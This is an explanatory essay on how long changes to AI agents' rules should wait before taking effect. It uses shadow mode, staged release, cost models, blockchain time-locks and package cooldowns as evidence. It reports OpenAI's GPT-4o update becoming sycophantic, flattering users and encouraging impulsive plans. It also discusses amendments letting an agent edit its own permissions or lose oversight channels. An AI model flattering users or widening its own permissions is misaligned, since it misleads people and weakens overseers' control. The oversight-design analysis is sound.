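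This works because the list of fields and values, called the schema, is fixed and finite. The result doesn't cover anything the schema leaves out. For example, if the schema has no field for whether the customer has already received a replacement, no check on the rules can reveal that the agent will pay customers who have.

Now suppose the shop writes the same policy in the agent's prompt: "Refund reasonable requests up to $300, except for gift cards." A language model has to interpret this, and customers can phrase a request in endless ways. One may claim that a gift card was really a bank transfer. The same request may also get different answers on different runs. The shop can test a thousand conversations, but they will be only a sample, and the rarer a bad answer is, the more conversations it takes to find one. Comparing the old and new prompts also covers only a sample of conversations,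 and some of the differences may be random.

Most real agents combine a language model with coded rules. In VEPA, the model first reads what the agent is about to do and fills in the fields, and the rules then determine whether the action is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees cover only the rules. If the model writes "card" where the payment record is blank, the rule will allow a refund based on a wrong fact, even though the rule itself works correctly. Moving a rule from the prompt into code still reduces how much must be tested by sampling, because testers can then concentrate on whether the model fills in the fields correctly.

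### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new policy decides on live requests, but the old policy's decisions take effect. *VeriWeave Govern* places shadow mode second in a four-phase rollout. In the first phase, the system only logs what the agent tries to do. In the second, people review the cases where the system's decisions differ from existing practice. Operators then enforce the new rules for a few well-understood kinds of action, and finally for most kinds.

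The whole delay of a time-lock can serve as a shadow period, in which a copy of the system makes trial decisions under the new policy without acting on them. For coded rules, the extra computing is trivial. VeriWeave took about 10 milliseconds per request in one test, including writing its log. The shadow copy should have no credentials for any tool, so that a set-up mistake can't turn a trial decision into a real payment.

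In shadow mode, customers supply the test cases. If one request in 5,000 arrives with a blank payment method, a busy shop will find that out within days, even if no tester thought of it. Shadow mode also shows how much work a change will create, because a shop can count the harmless cases a new rule would send to people before committing to it. VeriWeave warns that if there are too many of these, teams may start to approve them mechanically or go around the system.

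Replaying logged cases under a new policy can't show how people would have reacted to its decisions. The log can show that the policy would have paid a $290 refund, but not that the customer would have told others how easy it was to get. With prompt changes and model updates, the problem starts sooner, because once the new version's reply differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recorded conversation follows from a reply the new version didn't give.

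### Human reading and the GPT-4o update

None of the checks so far can settle whether the amendment is a good idea, but a human reviewer can consider that question. The reviewer needs to see the amendment itself, since the proposer's description may not match it. VeriWeave is meant to help by generating small variations on a decision. In one example, the system allows a request, sends it for review if a piece of evidence is missing, and denies it if the data are secret and the destination is external. A reviewer can judge these three cases more easily than a page of conditions.

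But these checks must also give some weight to what people notice. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

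OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions, including questions about behaviour, "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company's experts, who talk to each new model before launch, didn't name sycophancy as a problem either, but some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

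The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial in separate tests but together may have made the model more sycophantic. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Amendments to an agent's rules could also combine to cause problems that separate tests miss. If three are queued, reviewers should test the policy that results from all three, because that is the policy customers will get.

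OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It also committed to blocking releases based on people's impressions, even when the numbers look good. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before launch, and it would announce even subtle updates.

A timer alone would have helped little here, since by OpenAI's account the tests were finished and the results were favourable. A gate that used OpenAI's definition of a pass would also have let the release through. The testers' remarks already contained the useful information, but the process did not allow a release to be stopped because of them. In a time-lock, a reviewer who says that something feels off should be able to record an INDETERMINATE, so that the change waits until somebody has investigated.

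### Waiting and staged release

OpenAI also said that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. This is the main argument for a staged release, in which operators apply a change to a small share of use first and widen it if nothing goes wrong. A change waiting in a queue can't hurt anyone, but it also provides no evidence of how it works in real use. Operators can get that evidence from a staged release, though it exposes some people to the risk.

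Releasing a faulty change to a small share of requests first does much less harm than a full release, but it also gives the operators much less to notice. If a shop gets 20,000 refund requests a day and a faulty amendment mishandles one in 500, a release to 1 per cent of requests will cause a bad decision every two or three days, compared with 40 a day under a full release. The operators also have to measure the right thing. OpenAI's small trial was a first stage of this kind, and its results were misleadingly good.

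Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 shows how a staged release can fail to test the change that causes the damage. Google's Service Control system checks customers' requests against quotas and other policies. On 29 May, Google added code to it for extra quota checks and released the code region by region. According to the incident report, which Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces on its status page, the faulty part of the code never ran during this release because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it.

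That policy change, made at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, mistakenly contained blank fields. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the policy data spread around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, and again each time it restarted.

Cyber Security News reports that Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had an emergency switch in place within 40. The incident still lasted three hours, according to the timings in thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates*. Most regions recovered within two hours, but an overloaded database delayed recovery in one large region. In the commentary *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, software engineer Congdon (2025) calls the lack of a gradual rollout the most embarrassing admission in Google's report. The new code had no feature flag, a setting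 that Google uses to switch a feature on gradually.

Google's faulty code had been live for two weeks before it failed, but nothing triggered the fault in that time, so another week of waiting would not have revealed it either. A simple check for blank fields in the policy data, or a trial run against a copy of Service Control, would probably have exposed the problem before the data spread. Releasing the policy data in stages would have confined the crash to one region. Staging has to apply to whatever changes behaviour, which here was the policy as well as the code.

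For an AI agent, this means the enforcement point must be able to apply two policy bundles at once and record which one it applied to each request. The two approaches can also be combined, so that an amendment runs in shadow mode during its delay, then takes effect for 1 per cent of requests, and requires a new recorded pass of the checks before each further step.

Staging is a poor defence when a change can do all its damage in one use. At Drift, a single transfer of administrative control let the attackers empty the exchange. An amendment that lets an agent edit its own permissions is similar, and applying it to 1 per cent of requests would be enough to do the damage. Changes like these have to be checked while they are still in the queue.

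## How long the delay should be

A time-lock enforces a delay of two hours or two months equally well, so whoever sets the delay has to work out how long people need to find a fault and stop the change.

### Four steps

Stopping a bad change takes four steps. Somebody must notice that it is waiting, verify what it does, decide whether to cancel it, and act on that decision. The delay should therefore satisfy

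*D* ≥ *T*<sub>notice</sub> + *T*<sub>verify</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>act</sub>.

The delay has to be long enough even in a week when a reviewer is ill, so average check times are a poor guide. The table gives invented figures for a shop that checks changes to its refund agent. Only one change in 20 takes longer than the time in the last column.

| Step | Typical time | Slow time |
|---|---|---|
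| Notice the change | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Verify it | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Decide | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Cancel it | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Total | 13 hours | 80 hours |

A 24-hour delay looks generous if every step takes its typical time, but a single slow step could use it up. The 80-hour total allows for all four steps being slow on the same change. That can happen because a public holiday slows all of them, though it would rarely happen if the steps were unrelated. The shop would do better to time whole reviews from start to finish and plan for the slow ones.

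Some votes can take much longer than the average, as they did at Compound, a lending service whose token holders decide on changes to its software. According to *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023), proposals there took an average of 1.64 days to reach the quorum, the minimum number of votes in favour, but 32 per cent took more than two days and the slowest took three. The real spread may be wider, because these figures leave out proposals that never reached the quorum.

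Objections may also come later than support. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) found that Compound's voters took 1.4 days on average to vote, and 1.58 days when they voted against a proposal. The gap is small, and among proposals that eventually took effect, the objectors were faster. Still, a delay that fits the average voter could be too short for some objectors.

A proposer can also choose when the delay starts. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for the Cardano blockchain, describes an attacker who submits a proposal on a weekend or holiday, when fewer votes are enough to pass it. One of the programme's open questions is whether participation on Cardano really drops at such times. In an office that works Monday to Friday, a change queued at 17:00 on Friday with a 48-hour delay becomes Ready at 17:00 on Sunday, before anyone is back at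 work. A 72-hour delay guarantees only one working day, and it takes 96 hours to guarantee two.

### Time to leave

People outside the organisation usually can't cancel a change, but they may be able to leave before it takes effect. Stiehle and colleagues give the example of a time-lock that lets an organisation withdraw its funds before an upgrade it dislikes. The delay then also has to leave enough time for the withdrawal, and the people who want the change may control how long withdrawing takes.

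Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits analysed this problem for rollups in *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups* (2024). A rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain such as Ethereum and posts the results there. Programs on the main chain hold users' money, and the rollup's administrators can upgrade those programs. If the operator ignores a withdrawal request, the user can put it in a "forced queue" on the main chain. The rollup can't complete another block until it processes the request at the head of that queue.

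A delay on upgrades is useless to a user if leaving takes longer than the delay. The rollup dYdX had a delay of at least 48 hours on upgrades, and Chaliasos and colleagues argue that a forced withdrawal there should therefore take effect within 48 hours. Otherwise a user could spot malicious code in the first hour and still be unable to withdraw before the upgrade took effect.

Even a long delay may not be enough. The researchers described the rules in Alloy, a language for modelling systems, and used its software to search for sequences of events that broke them. They found one that defeats a one-week wait before any upgrade, a policy many people consider the safest available. A user puts a request in the forced queue. The administrators then announce an upgrade that bans requests of that kind, and the week passes before the rollup has processed hers. When the upgrade takes effect, her request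 is forbidden but still at the head of the queue, so the whole rollup freezes. An attacker could also flood the queue so that honest users' requests don't reach the front in time.

Their solution has four steps:

1. The administrators announce the upgrade on the main chain.
2. For a fixed period, users can add requests to the forced queue.
3. The rollup stops accepting forced requests and works through the ones it has.
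4. When the queue is empty, the upgrade takes effect.

If *e* is the moment at which the rollup finishes the last request that arrived in time, the timing condition becomes

*x* ≥ max(*q* + *D*, *e*).

This works like the verification gate, except that the upgrade waits until everyone who asked to leave in time has left. An operator that is slow to let them leave only delays its own upgrade.

A request made after the fixed period is too late. The proof relies on Alloy, which checks only small cases, for example sequences of up to 20 events, so it could miss a failure that needs 21. The proof also holds only if the main chain itself keeps working.

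The same problem can arise with an AI product. Suppose a company queues an amendment, with a seven-day delay, that lets its assistant use customers' old conversations when it answers other people. If deleting an account takes up to 30 days, a customer who requests deletion on the first day may still have conversations in the system when the new rule takes effect. The company could extend the delay to more than 30 days, or keep the seven days and hold the amendment until it has completed every deletion requested in that time. It must also keep the deletion page working throughout. Some people, such as employees who have to use the assistant at work, can't leave however long the delay is.

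### What waiting costs and saves

A longer delay gives reviewers more time to find a defect but also postpones the benefits of a good change. A simple model with made-up figures illustrates how to balance the two.

Let *p* be the chance that a change has a serious defect and *L* the loss if the defect goes live. (In this section, *L* is a sum of money, not the lag it stood for earlier.) Let λ be the daily rate at which reviewers find defects, and *c* the cost of each day's wait. With *D* in days, the chance that a defect survives the delay is e<sup>−λ*D*</sup>, so the expected cost is

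*pL*e<sup>−λ*D*</sup> + *cD*.

Another day is worth waiting as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than *c*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

*D* = ln(λ*pL*/*c*) / λ,

if λ*pL* is greater than *c*. Otherwise the best delay is zero.

If a change has a 2 per cent chance of a defect (*p*), a defect would cause a loss of $5 million (*L*), and waiting costs $2,000 a day (*c*), the best delay depends on how quickly reviewers find defects. At λ = 0.5, they find about 39 per cent of the remaining defects each day. Then λ*pL*/*c* is 25, and the best delay is ln(25)/0.5, or about 6.4 days.

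| Delay | Expected loss | Cost of waiting | Total | Total if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 days | $36,800 | $4,000 | $40,800 | $104,000 |
| 6.4 days | $4,100 | $12,800 | $16,900 | $112,800 |
| 14 days | $100 | $28,000 | $28,100 | $128,000 |

The exact length doesn't matter much, since any delay between five and eight days keeps the total below $18,300. Whether anyone looks at the change during the delay matters far more. In the last column, where nobody looks (λ = 0), the expected loss stays at $100,000 however long the change waits, and every day of delay adds $2,000.

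As reviewers get slower, the best delay first lengthens and then drops to zero. If they find only about 5 per cent of the remaining defects each day, it rises from 6.4 days to about 18, and the expected total is $76,700. Below about 2 per cent a day, it drops to zero because reviewers find too little to justify the wait. A company with slow reviewers will usually gain more by getting them to look sooner than by lengthening the delay.

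One way to estimate λ is to queue deliberately faulty changes, without telling the reviewers which they are, and measure how long the reviewers take to find each one. Reviewers' pay can also give a rough estimate. In the interviews in *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025), a participant calculates that if someone helps run a blockchain for $100 a week but needs $3,000 a week to live, the blockchain can expect one-thirtieth of that person's time. In a 40-hour week, that is 80 minutes to cover maintenance, finding supporters and reading proposals.

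The model is crude. It treats λ as constant, although nobody can find a defect before noticing the change. If reviewers take two days to start, those two days must be added to the 6.4. It assumes that whoever finds a defect can get the change cancelled. It counts every day of delay as equally harmful, whereas an outdated policy can become much more harmful after a deadline. It also uses a single λ for defects that a test would reveal in a minute and defects that appear only in rare cases.

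### Rare failures

For rare failures, the limit is the number of cases that reviewers can test. If a new policy fails in a fraction *f* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent cases is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure that occurs in a fraction *f* of cases, the checks have to run on about 3/*f* cases. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, that is about 30,000 cases.

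Suppose a shop's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, and the new policy runs in shadow mode during the delay. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure requires about 30,000 cases, which takes 15 days. A three-day delay covers only 6,000 cases, which reduces that chance to 45 per cent. With 6,000 cases, the chance reaches 95 per cent only for failures that occur in at least 1 in 2,000 cases.

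Replaying logged requests is much faster. At 10 milliseconds each, roughly what *VeriWeave Govern* reported for coded rules, 30,000 decisions take five minutes. If a language model needs five seconds per case and the shop runs 20 cases at once, the same 30,000 decisions take about two hours. The number of cases is therefore a reason for a long delay only if the shop needs new ones, as it may when old logs contain no requests about a product that went on sale this week. Somebody also has to recognise the failure, and one wrong refund among 30,000 decisions is easy to miss unless it appears in the decision diff.

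Staged releases have the same limit, made more severe by the small first stage. If the shop applies the new policy to 1 per cent of requests, it gets 20 cases a day. After one day it has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure only if the failure affects at least one request in seven. To have the same chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 failure, it would have to run that stage for more than four years. A day or two is long enough to reveal crashes and gross mistakes, but to find rarer failures, operators have to widen the release or watch it for much longer.

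Some problems also take time to appear, even when there are plenty of cases. OpenAI needed about three days to see that something was wrong with its GPT-4o update. Limiting the update to a small share of users for three days might have spared the rest, if the company had been measuring the right thing in that group.

### Forty-eight hours and seven days

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, examined ten DAOs, using software collected in November 2022. Three had a time-lock, including Compound with 48 hours and MolochDAO with seven days. Five had none. Four of those five instead required several trusted people to sign before a decision took effect.

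The two lengths served different purposes. At Compound, the delay gave a proposal's author time to cancel it after the vote. Most of the cancelled proposals had a mistake in their settings, and another proposal replaced them. MolochDAO had no way to cancel a proposal once it had passed, so its seven-day delay could only help members who wanted to prepare or leave.

Compound's 48-hour delay also came after a public vote, and votes in the ten DAOs lasted between two and seven days. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that 11 DAOs also wait one to seven days before voting starts, while eight have no such wait. Without it, an attacker could buy voting tokens and call a vote before anyone had time to respond. By the time a change reaches a DAO's time-lock, people may have been debating it for a week. If a company copies the 48-hour delay for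 changes its managers approve in private, outsiders first see each change when the delay begins.

The length can also vary with the type of change. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025), a study of DAOs on a blockchain called the Internet Computer, found that critical proposals took significantly longer to decide than others, most likely because the DAOs gave them a longer voting period. TRAX, one of the fastest of these DAOs, took about 8.5 hours on average to decide a proposal. People who run blockchain computers also disagree about the right length. The interviews in *Defining DLT Immutability* include a complaint about votes that lasted only two hours and another that seven days is "way too long" when markets are moving.

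Seven days is also the usual challenge period in optimistic rollups. These rollups treat the results their operator posts as correct unless somebody proves them wrong during that period, and users must wait until it ends to withdraw money. The wait applies to results rather than rule changes, but rollup designers have explained its length more carefully than DAOs usually explain the length of their delays.

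The main worry with optimistic rollups is that an attacker posts a false result and then keeps everyone's challenges off the main chain until the challenge period ends. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) points out that this gets exponentially harder as the period gets longer. Suppose an attacker can keep a challenge out of any single block with 99 per cent probability. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so there are 900 in three hours. If the outcomes for each block are independent, the chance of keeping the challenge out of all 900 is about 1 in 8,500. A proof may take several rounds, and the attacker can try to block each one, but this argument still supports a period of hours or perhaps a day.

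The rest of the week gives people time to coordinate a response. An attacker who controls enough of Ethereum can exclude a challenge from every block, so allowing more blocks won't help. The community would have to agree on a new version of the chain that leaves the attacker out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that the major rollups chose about seven days because Ethereum's community widely accepts that such an attack couldn't last longer without this kind of response. The figure is based on that shared judgement rather than on measurement. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) gives a more general rule, in which the period depends on network delays, how long the main chain takes to make a block final, and whether anyone is available to watch. The last condition relates to λ.

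### How quickly people catch bad software packages

The best data on how soon people find a malicious change comes from software packages, which are published pieces of code that other programs build on. An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, and automatic update tools may install it in thousands of projects. Many of these tools now let developers set a "cooldown", which rejects any version less than a certain number of days old.

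*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions, 41 in total. These versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

The results look weaker in William Woodruff's sample. Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025, and *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait could have missed the other two. Both samples contain only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so the true share that would outlast a week may be higher.

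These figures also test the cost model. If people found malicious versions at a constant rate, a median of 3.1 hours would mean a λ of about 5.4 a day, and with the same *p*, *L* and *c* as before, the best delay would be almost exactly one day. But at that rate fewer than one in 200 malicious versions would last a day, and in Santos-Grueiro's data 5 of the 41 did. Several came from the same attack, so they are not independent, but the gap is too large to ignore. People catch most malicious versions quickly and a few slowly. A delay based on the median would end before people caught the slow ones, which is why the delay should allow for the slow time of each of the four steps.

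Most developers who use a cooldown probably haven't done such a calculation. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the feature became generally available, 135 had adopted a cooldown. Of the general delays still set at that point, 64.3 per cent were seven days. Among the projects that gave security as their only reason for adopting one, more than half had acted on a warning from a program that scans settings for risks. Few projects set different delays for large and small updates. Seven days seems to be a convention here, as it is for rollups.

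The JavaScript package installer pnpm has had a one-day default delay since version 11, though it still allows a version less than a day old if no older one fits. Tanaka and colleagues explain that the update tool Renovate introduced a wait in 2019 for an unrelated reason. The package registry npm lets publishers withdraw a version within 72 hours, which could break the software of anyone who had already adopted it.

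*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that cooldowns also delay bug fixes and security patches, and questions whether they work. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a developer who waits is relying on somebody else to install the new version first and find the problem. If everybody waited seven days, nobody would test the new version during that time (λ in the model would be zero for the whole delay), and a malicious version would be just as dangerous on the eighth day.

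In a Lobsters forum discussion of that essay, started by carlana, the writer of the original proposal agreed that developers who wait are free-riding, but on security companies that earn money by finding malicious code quickly rather than on other developers. According to the reply, those companies found the malicious versions in recent attacks by scanning them. Users were also harmed, but the discovery didn't depend on that harm. This answers the objection as long as the companies keep scanning, because they examine new versions as soon as they appear, whether or not anybody has installed them.

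The reply doesn't help a company that wants to delay changes to its own agent's rules. Nobody outside can scan a private rule bundle, and no user will run into its faults while it waits in the queue, so only the company's own tests and reviewers can find them. The package figures come from public code and paid scanners, so a company shouldn't expect its staff to find a bad amendment in three hours.

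### Sixty seconds

Some systems have to change a rule faster than any person can review it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) works through a hypothetical example. At 13:20 on a summer day, an agent for the electricity grid asks an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts from 14:00 to 16:00. The building has 60 seconds to commit. It could cut demand by letting the rooms get warmer, but its rules set a maximum of 26°C.

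An agent that represents the tenants may relax this limit by up to one degree in return for compensation. Another rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28°C in occupied rooms. No agent can change that ceiling alone; a change requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and a person's approval.

The building's agent sends its first plan to an independent program at 13:20:15. The program predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, or 28.5°C with a one-degree margin for error, and rejects the plan four seconds later. The agent revises the plan to cool the building in advance and make a smaller cut. The prediction with the margin is now 27.9°C, and the program accepts the plan at 13:20:47, 13 seconds before the deadline. The tenants' limit has risen from 26 to 27°C in under a minute.

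The model's constant daily cost *c* doesn't fit this case, because waiting costs almost nothing for the first 60 seconds and then the building loses the whole contract. Human reviewers' λ is effectively zero over that minute, so a delay that short would be useless for human review, and any longer delay would make the commitment impossible.

But the delay can apply to the rule that sets how far an agent may adjust a limit, instead of to each adjustment. The tenants' agent can act within seconds because somebody agreed beforehand that it could relax the limit by one degree. Raising that allowance to three degrees, or the absolute ceiling to 30°C, is not urgent and could wait a week. Ghoroghi doesn't say how long the notice for such changes should be. Similarly, a refund agent could adjust its own limit between $200 and $500 at any time, while changes to the $500 maximum would go through the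 time-lock. People then review the range once instead of reviewing every adjustment, and they have to judge the worst setting the range allows, because the agent may choose it.

### Faster tests and slower people

AI systems can already run tests and read proposed rules, and they will probably get faster at it. If an AI system cut verification in the shop's table from the slow time of 30 hours to one, the total would fall from 80 hours to 51. Reviewers could also notice a change almost instantly if the lock alerts them, though they might not read a midnight alert until morning. Deciding and cancelling would still take 26 hours as long as people do both.

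The cost model gives a similar result. Suppose machines can find half of the serious defects, such as a missing exclusion for unknown payment methods, at a rate of 20 a day. Only people can find the other half, such as a policy that works as written but treats bereaved customers badly, and they do so at the old rate of 0.5 a day. The best delay then falls from 6.4 days to about 5.1. If machines could find every defect at the faster rate, it would be about eight hours. The even split is invented, but with any split, the defects that only people can find determine how long the delay should be once the machines have finished.

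A company that automates its tests and cuts the delay in proportion could leave its people too little time to decide. To make the delay much shorter, it has to speed up the human steps too, for instance by appointing a second person who can cancel changes on weekends or having the test report ready when the reviewers start work. It would also have to check that the reviewers can keep up with the number of changes, because faster tests make it easier to queue more.

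## When waiting does harm: urgent changes and changes that tighten the rules

The old policy stays in force while a change waits in the queue. That does little harm if the old policy is sound and the new one is merely better, but sometimes the old policy is causing the harm that the change is meant to stop.

### An identity check that should have stopped

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a case from a working financial system in which AI agents checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. Some applicants had to pass an extra check. The company's compliance team then exempted those above a certain credit score, and an automatic feed delivered the new policy text. But a person had to sign off each new version before the agents could use it, and nobody had yet signed off this one, so the agents kept imposing the extra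 check on customers who no longer needed it.

Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The authors say the unnecessary checks may have exposed the company to a complaint under US rules on unfair practices. They don't say how long the gap lasted or how many customers it affected, and the audit records are confidential. They also contradict themselves about the sign-off step, describing it in one passage as the cause of this failure and in another as the remedy that followed it.

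The step was a check that the change had to pass before taking effect, with no minimum wait. A time-lock would have created the same gap and guaranteed that it lasted at least as long as the delay.

Guda and colleagues propose treating a new version that has arrived but isn't yet approved as a sign that the current rule will soon be replaced. The system would then send the affected cases to a person instead of applying the current rule. They don't report having deployed this. The decision diff would show which cases to send, here only the applicants above the threshold score.

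This remedy also has drawbacks. In the same deployment, the agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, while cases that went to people took up to a week. Some applicants might have preferred the unnecessary check to the delay. If any draft in the queue is enough to divert cases, anyone who can submit drafts can also overload the reviewers.

### Compound's faulty upgrade

Compound, the lending service with the 48-hour time-lock, rewards its users with its own token, COMP. Proposal 62 changed how the service calculated these rewards. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* dates the proposal's creation to 21 September 2021. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) records that it passed with 729,781 votes in favour and none against, and took effect on 29 September. The new code contained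 a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned, and nobody stopped the change during the roughly one week that the code was open to inspection.

The same process then delayed the repair. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that built Compound, said nobody had a control to switch off the rewards and any change needed seven days. BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug* divides the seven days into two of review, three of voting and two of time-lock, so the lock accounted for less than a third of the wait.

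When The Block published its article, users had claimed up to about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, and Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP. During the wait, nearly $70 million more in COMP moved from a reserve into the faulty contract. Leshner then raised his estimate of the amount at risk to 490,000 COMP, according to AMBCrypto's *Losses of up to 490,000 COMP estimated*.

Compound Digest reported on 14 October that users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, about 200,000 were still missing, and 130,000 had never left the contract. Users had therefore wrongly claimed about 363,000 in all, more than half of them after The Block's article. A switch that paused the rewards on the first day could have prevented those later claims. In the previous section's cost model, with the same figures, the best delay is zero once waiting costs $50,000 a day, and Compound was losing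 millions.

AMBCrypto reports that the developers had hoped to install a fix before anyone spotted the weakness. A public queue makes that harder, because anyone who reads a queued security fix can work out what it repairs and how many days remain to exploit the weakness.

Even so, the wait did some good. Within hours of the discovery, a member submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off the rewards until a proper fix was ready. It passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have made some transactions fail and broken other companies' software that collected COMP. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without these problems and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade. The stopgap could not have been used until two days before the full repair, so it had lost most of its value.

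### Two speeds

The usual solution is to delay changes that loosen the rules and apply changes that tighten them at once. Goujon's design for corporate AI agents makes the same distinction, but requires two signatures for a loosening change instead of a waiting period. Either of two named officials can lower a ceiling, remove a class of action or revoke a permit with immediate effect, and notifies everyone else afterwards. Goujon's reason is that refusing an action creates no new security risk.

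He also limits the fast route to controls that the signed policy already contains, so officials can lower a ceiling but can't write a new rule. The restriction then goes through the ordinary process, with drafting and two signatures.

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, sorts changes more finely. AESP, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, controls AI agents that spend their owner's money. It recognises eight kinds of change that need special approval:

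| Change to the agent's policy | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| Raise any spending limit | Biometric check, such as a fingerprint |
| Widen the agent's scope, for example from payments to negotiation | Biometric check |
| Clear the list of permitted recipients | Biometric check |
| Add a permitted recipient | Confirm in the app |
| Remove the limit on operating hours | Confirm in the app |
| Lower the minimum balance | Confirm in the app |
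| Stop reviewing the agent's first payment | Confirm in the app |
| Extend the policy's expiry date | Confirm in the app |

All eight changes loosen the rules. AESP has no waiting period, so a higher limit can take effect moments after the owner approves it. A designer could add a waiting period, with a longer one for the three changes that need a biometric check.

Neither design has evidence from use. Wang has built AESP and run 208 software tests covering all eight kinds of change, but these show only that the program sorts changes as Wang intended. Wang has also planned a trial with 1,500 artificial payment requests but deferred reporting the results. The trial would measure whether the protocol blocks bad payments, not whether it catches bad policy changes.

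The two-speed rule would have allowed an immediate pause at Compound, but it would not have helped the credit applicants, because dropping an identity check loosens the rules and would still have had to wait.

### When the direction misleads

One kind of change in Wang's table looks like a restriction but actually loosens the rules. Suppose an agent may pay only one supplier, and the owner removes that supplier from the list. The agent can now pay anyone, because AESP treats an empty list as no restriction. Wang's classifier detects this case and requires a biometric check.

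The classifier misses others because it checks for particular edits. An AESP policy can restrict which blockchains and transaction types the agent may use, but adding to either list isn't one of the eight kinds. Extending the operating hours from eight a day to 23 isn't either, because only removing the limit counts. If an agent has several policies, AESP allows a payment when any one of them permits it, so even a new policy that looks strict can only add to what the agent may do. The owner has to sign every new policy, but the table has no row for adding one.

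Comparing decisions, as a decision diff does, works better than comparing edits. Rank the possible decisions as

refuse < ask a person < allow.

If old(*e*) and new(*e*) are the decisions on a case *e* under the complete old and new policies, the change tightens the rules only if

new(*e*) ≤ old(*e*) for every case *e*.

An amendment counts as loosening if even one case moves up the ranking. This test detects the emptied recipient list, the longer hours and the extra policy, as long as the cases include, for each of these changes, a payment that it newly allows.

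Suppose a shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $500 and sends larger ones to staff. An amendment lowers the limit to $300 and lets a second AI model decide everything above it. The limit is lower, but a $900 refund that used to need a person's approval can now go through without it. A decision diff that records only "paid" or "not paid" could miss this if the second model made the same choices as the staff, so the diff also has to record who made each decision.

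The comparison can also produce an empty result when something important has changed. Suppose an agent that reads a company's email has a tool for reporting suspected fraud or harassment to the compliance team. Removing the tool reduces what the agent can do, and customer requests still get the same answers. But the compliance team loses a way to learn about abuse, possibly abuse by the manager who asked for the change. Switching off a log or removing a canceller's access to the queue would do similar damage.

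Other restrictions are dangerous because they stop the agent from acting. Suppose an agent monitors an office building's boilers and can shut one down if it overheats. A new rule forbids it to switch off any equipment without a person's approval. Every affected decision moves down the ranking, from "allow" to "ask a person", so the change passes as tightening. If a boiler then overheats at three in the morning and nobody answers the phone, the agent can't shut it down. Goujon argues that refusal adds no risk, but this is true only if doing nothing is safe. He excludes aircraft controls, nuclear plants and medical implants from his model, but the same problem can arise with an ordinary boiler.

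A classifier should therefore let a change skip the delay only if it meets three conditions. No case may move up the ranking under the complete policy. The people who approve, watch and stop the agent must keep their powers and their information. And for every action the change newly blocks, it must be safe for the agent not to act. A program can check the first condition for coded rules. People have to judge the other two, ideally in advance, by listing the tools and channels that no fast change may touch.

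Compound's Proposal 63 would have failed the third condition, because other companies' software depended on the payments it stopped. A pause could still have been an option. With a list of the integrations it would break, members could have accepted the damage in advance or built a switch that avoided it.

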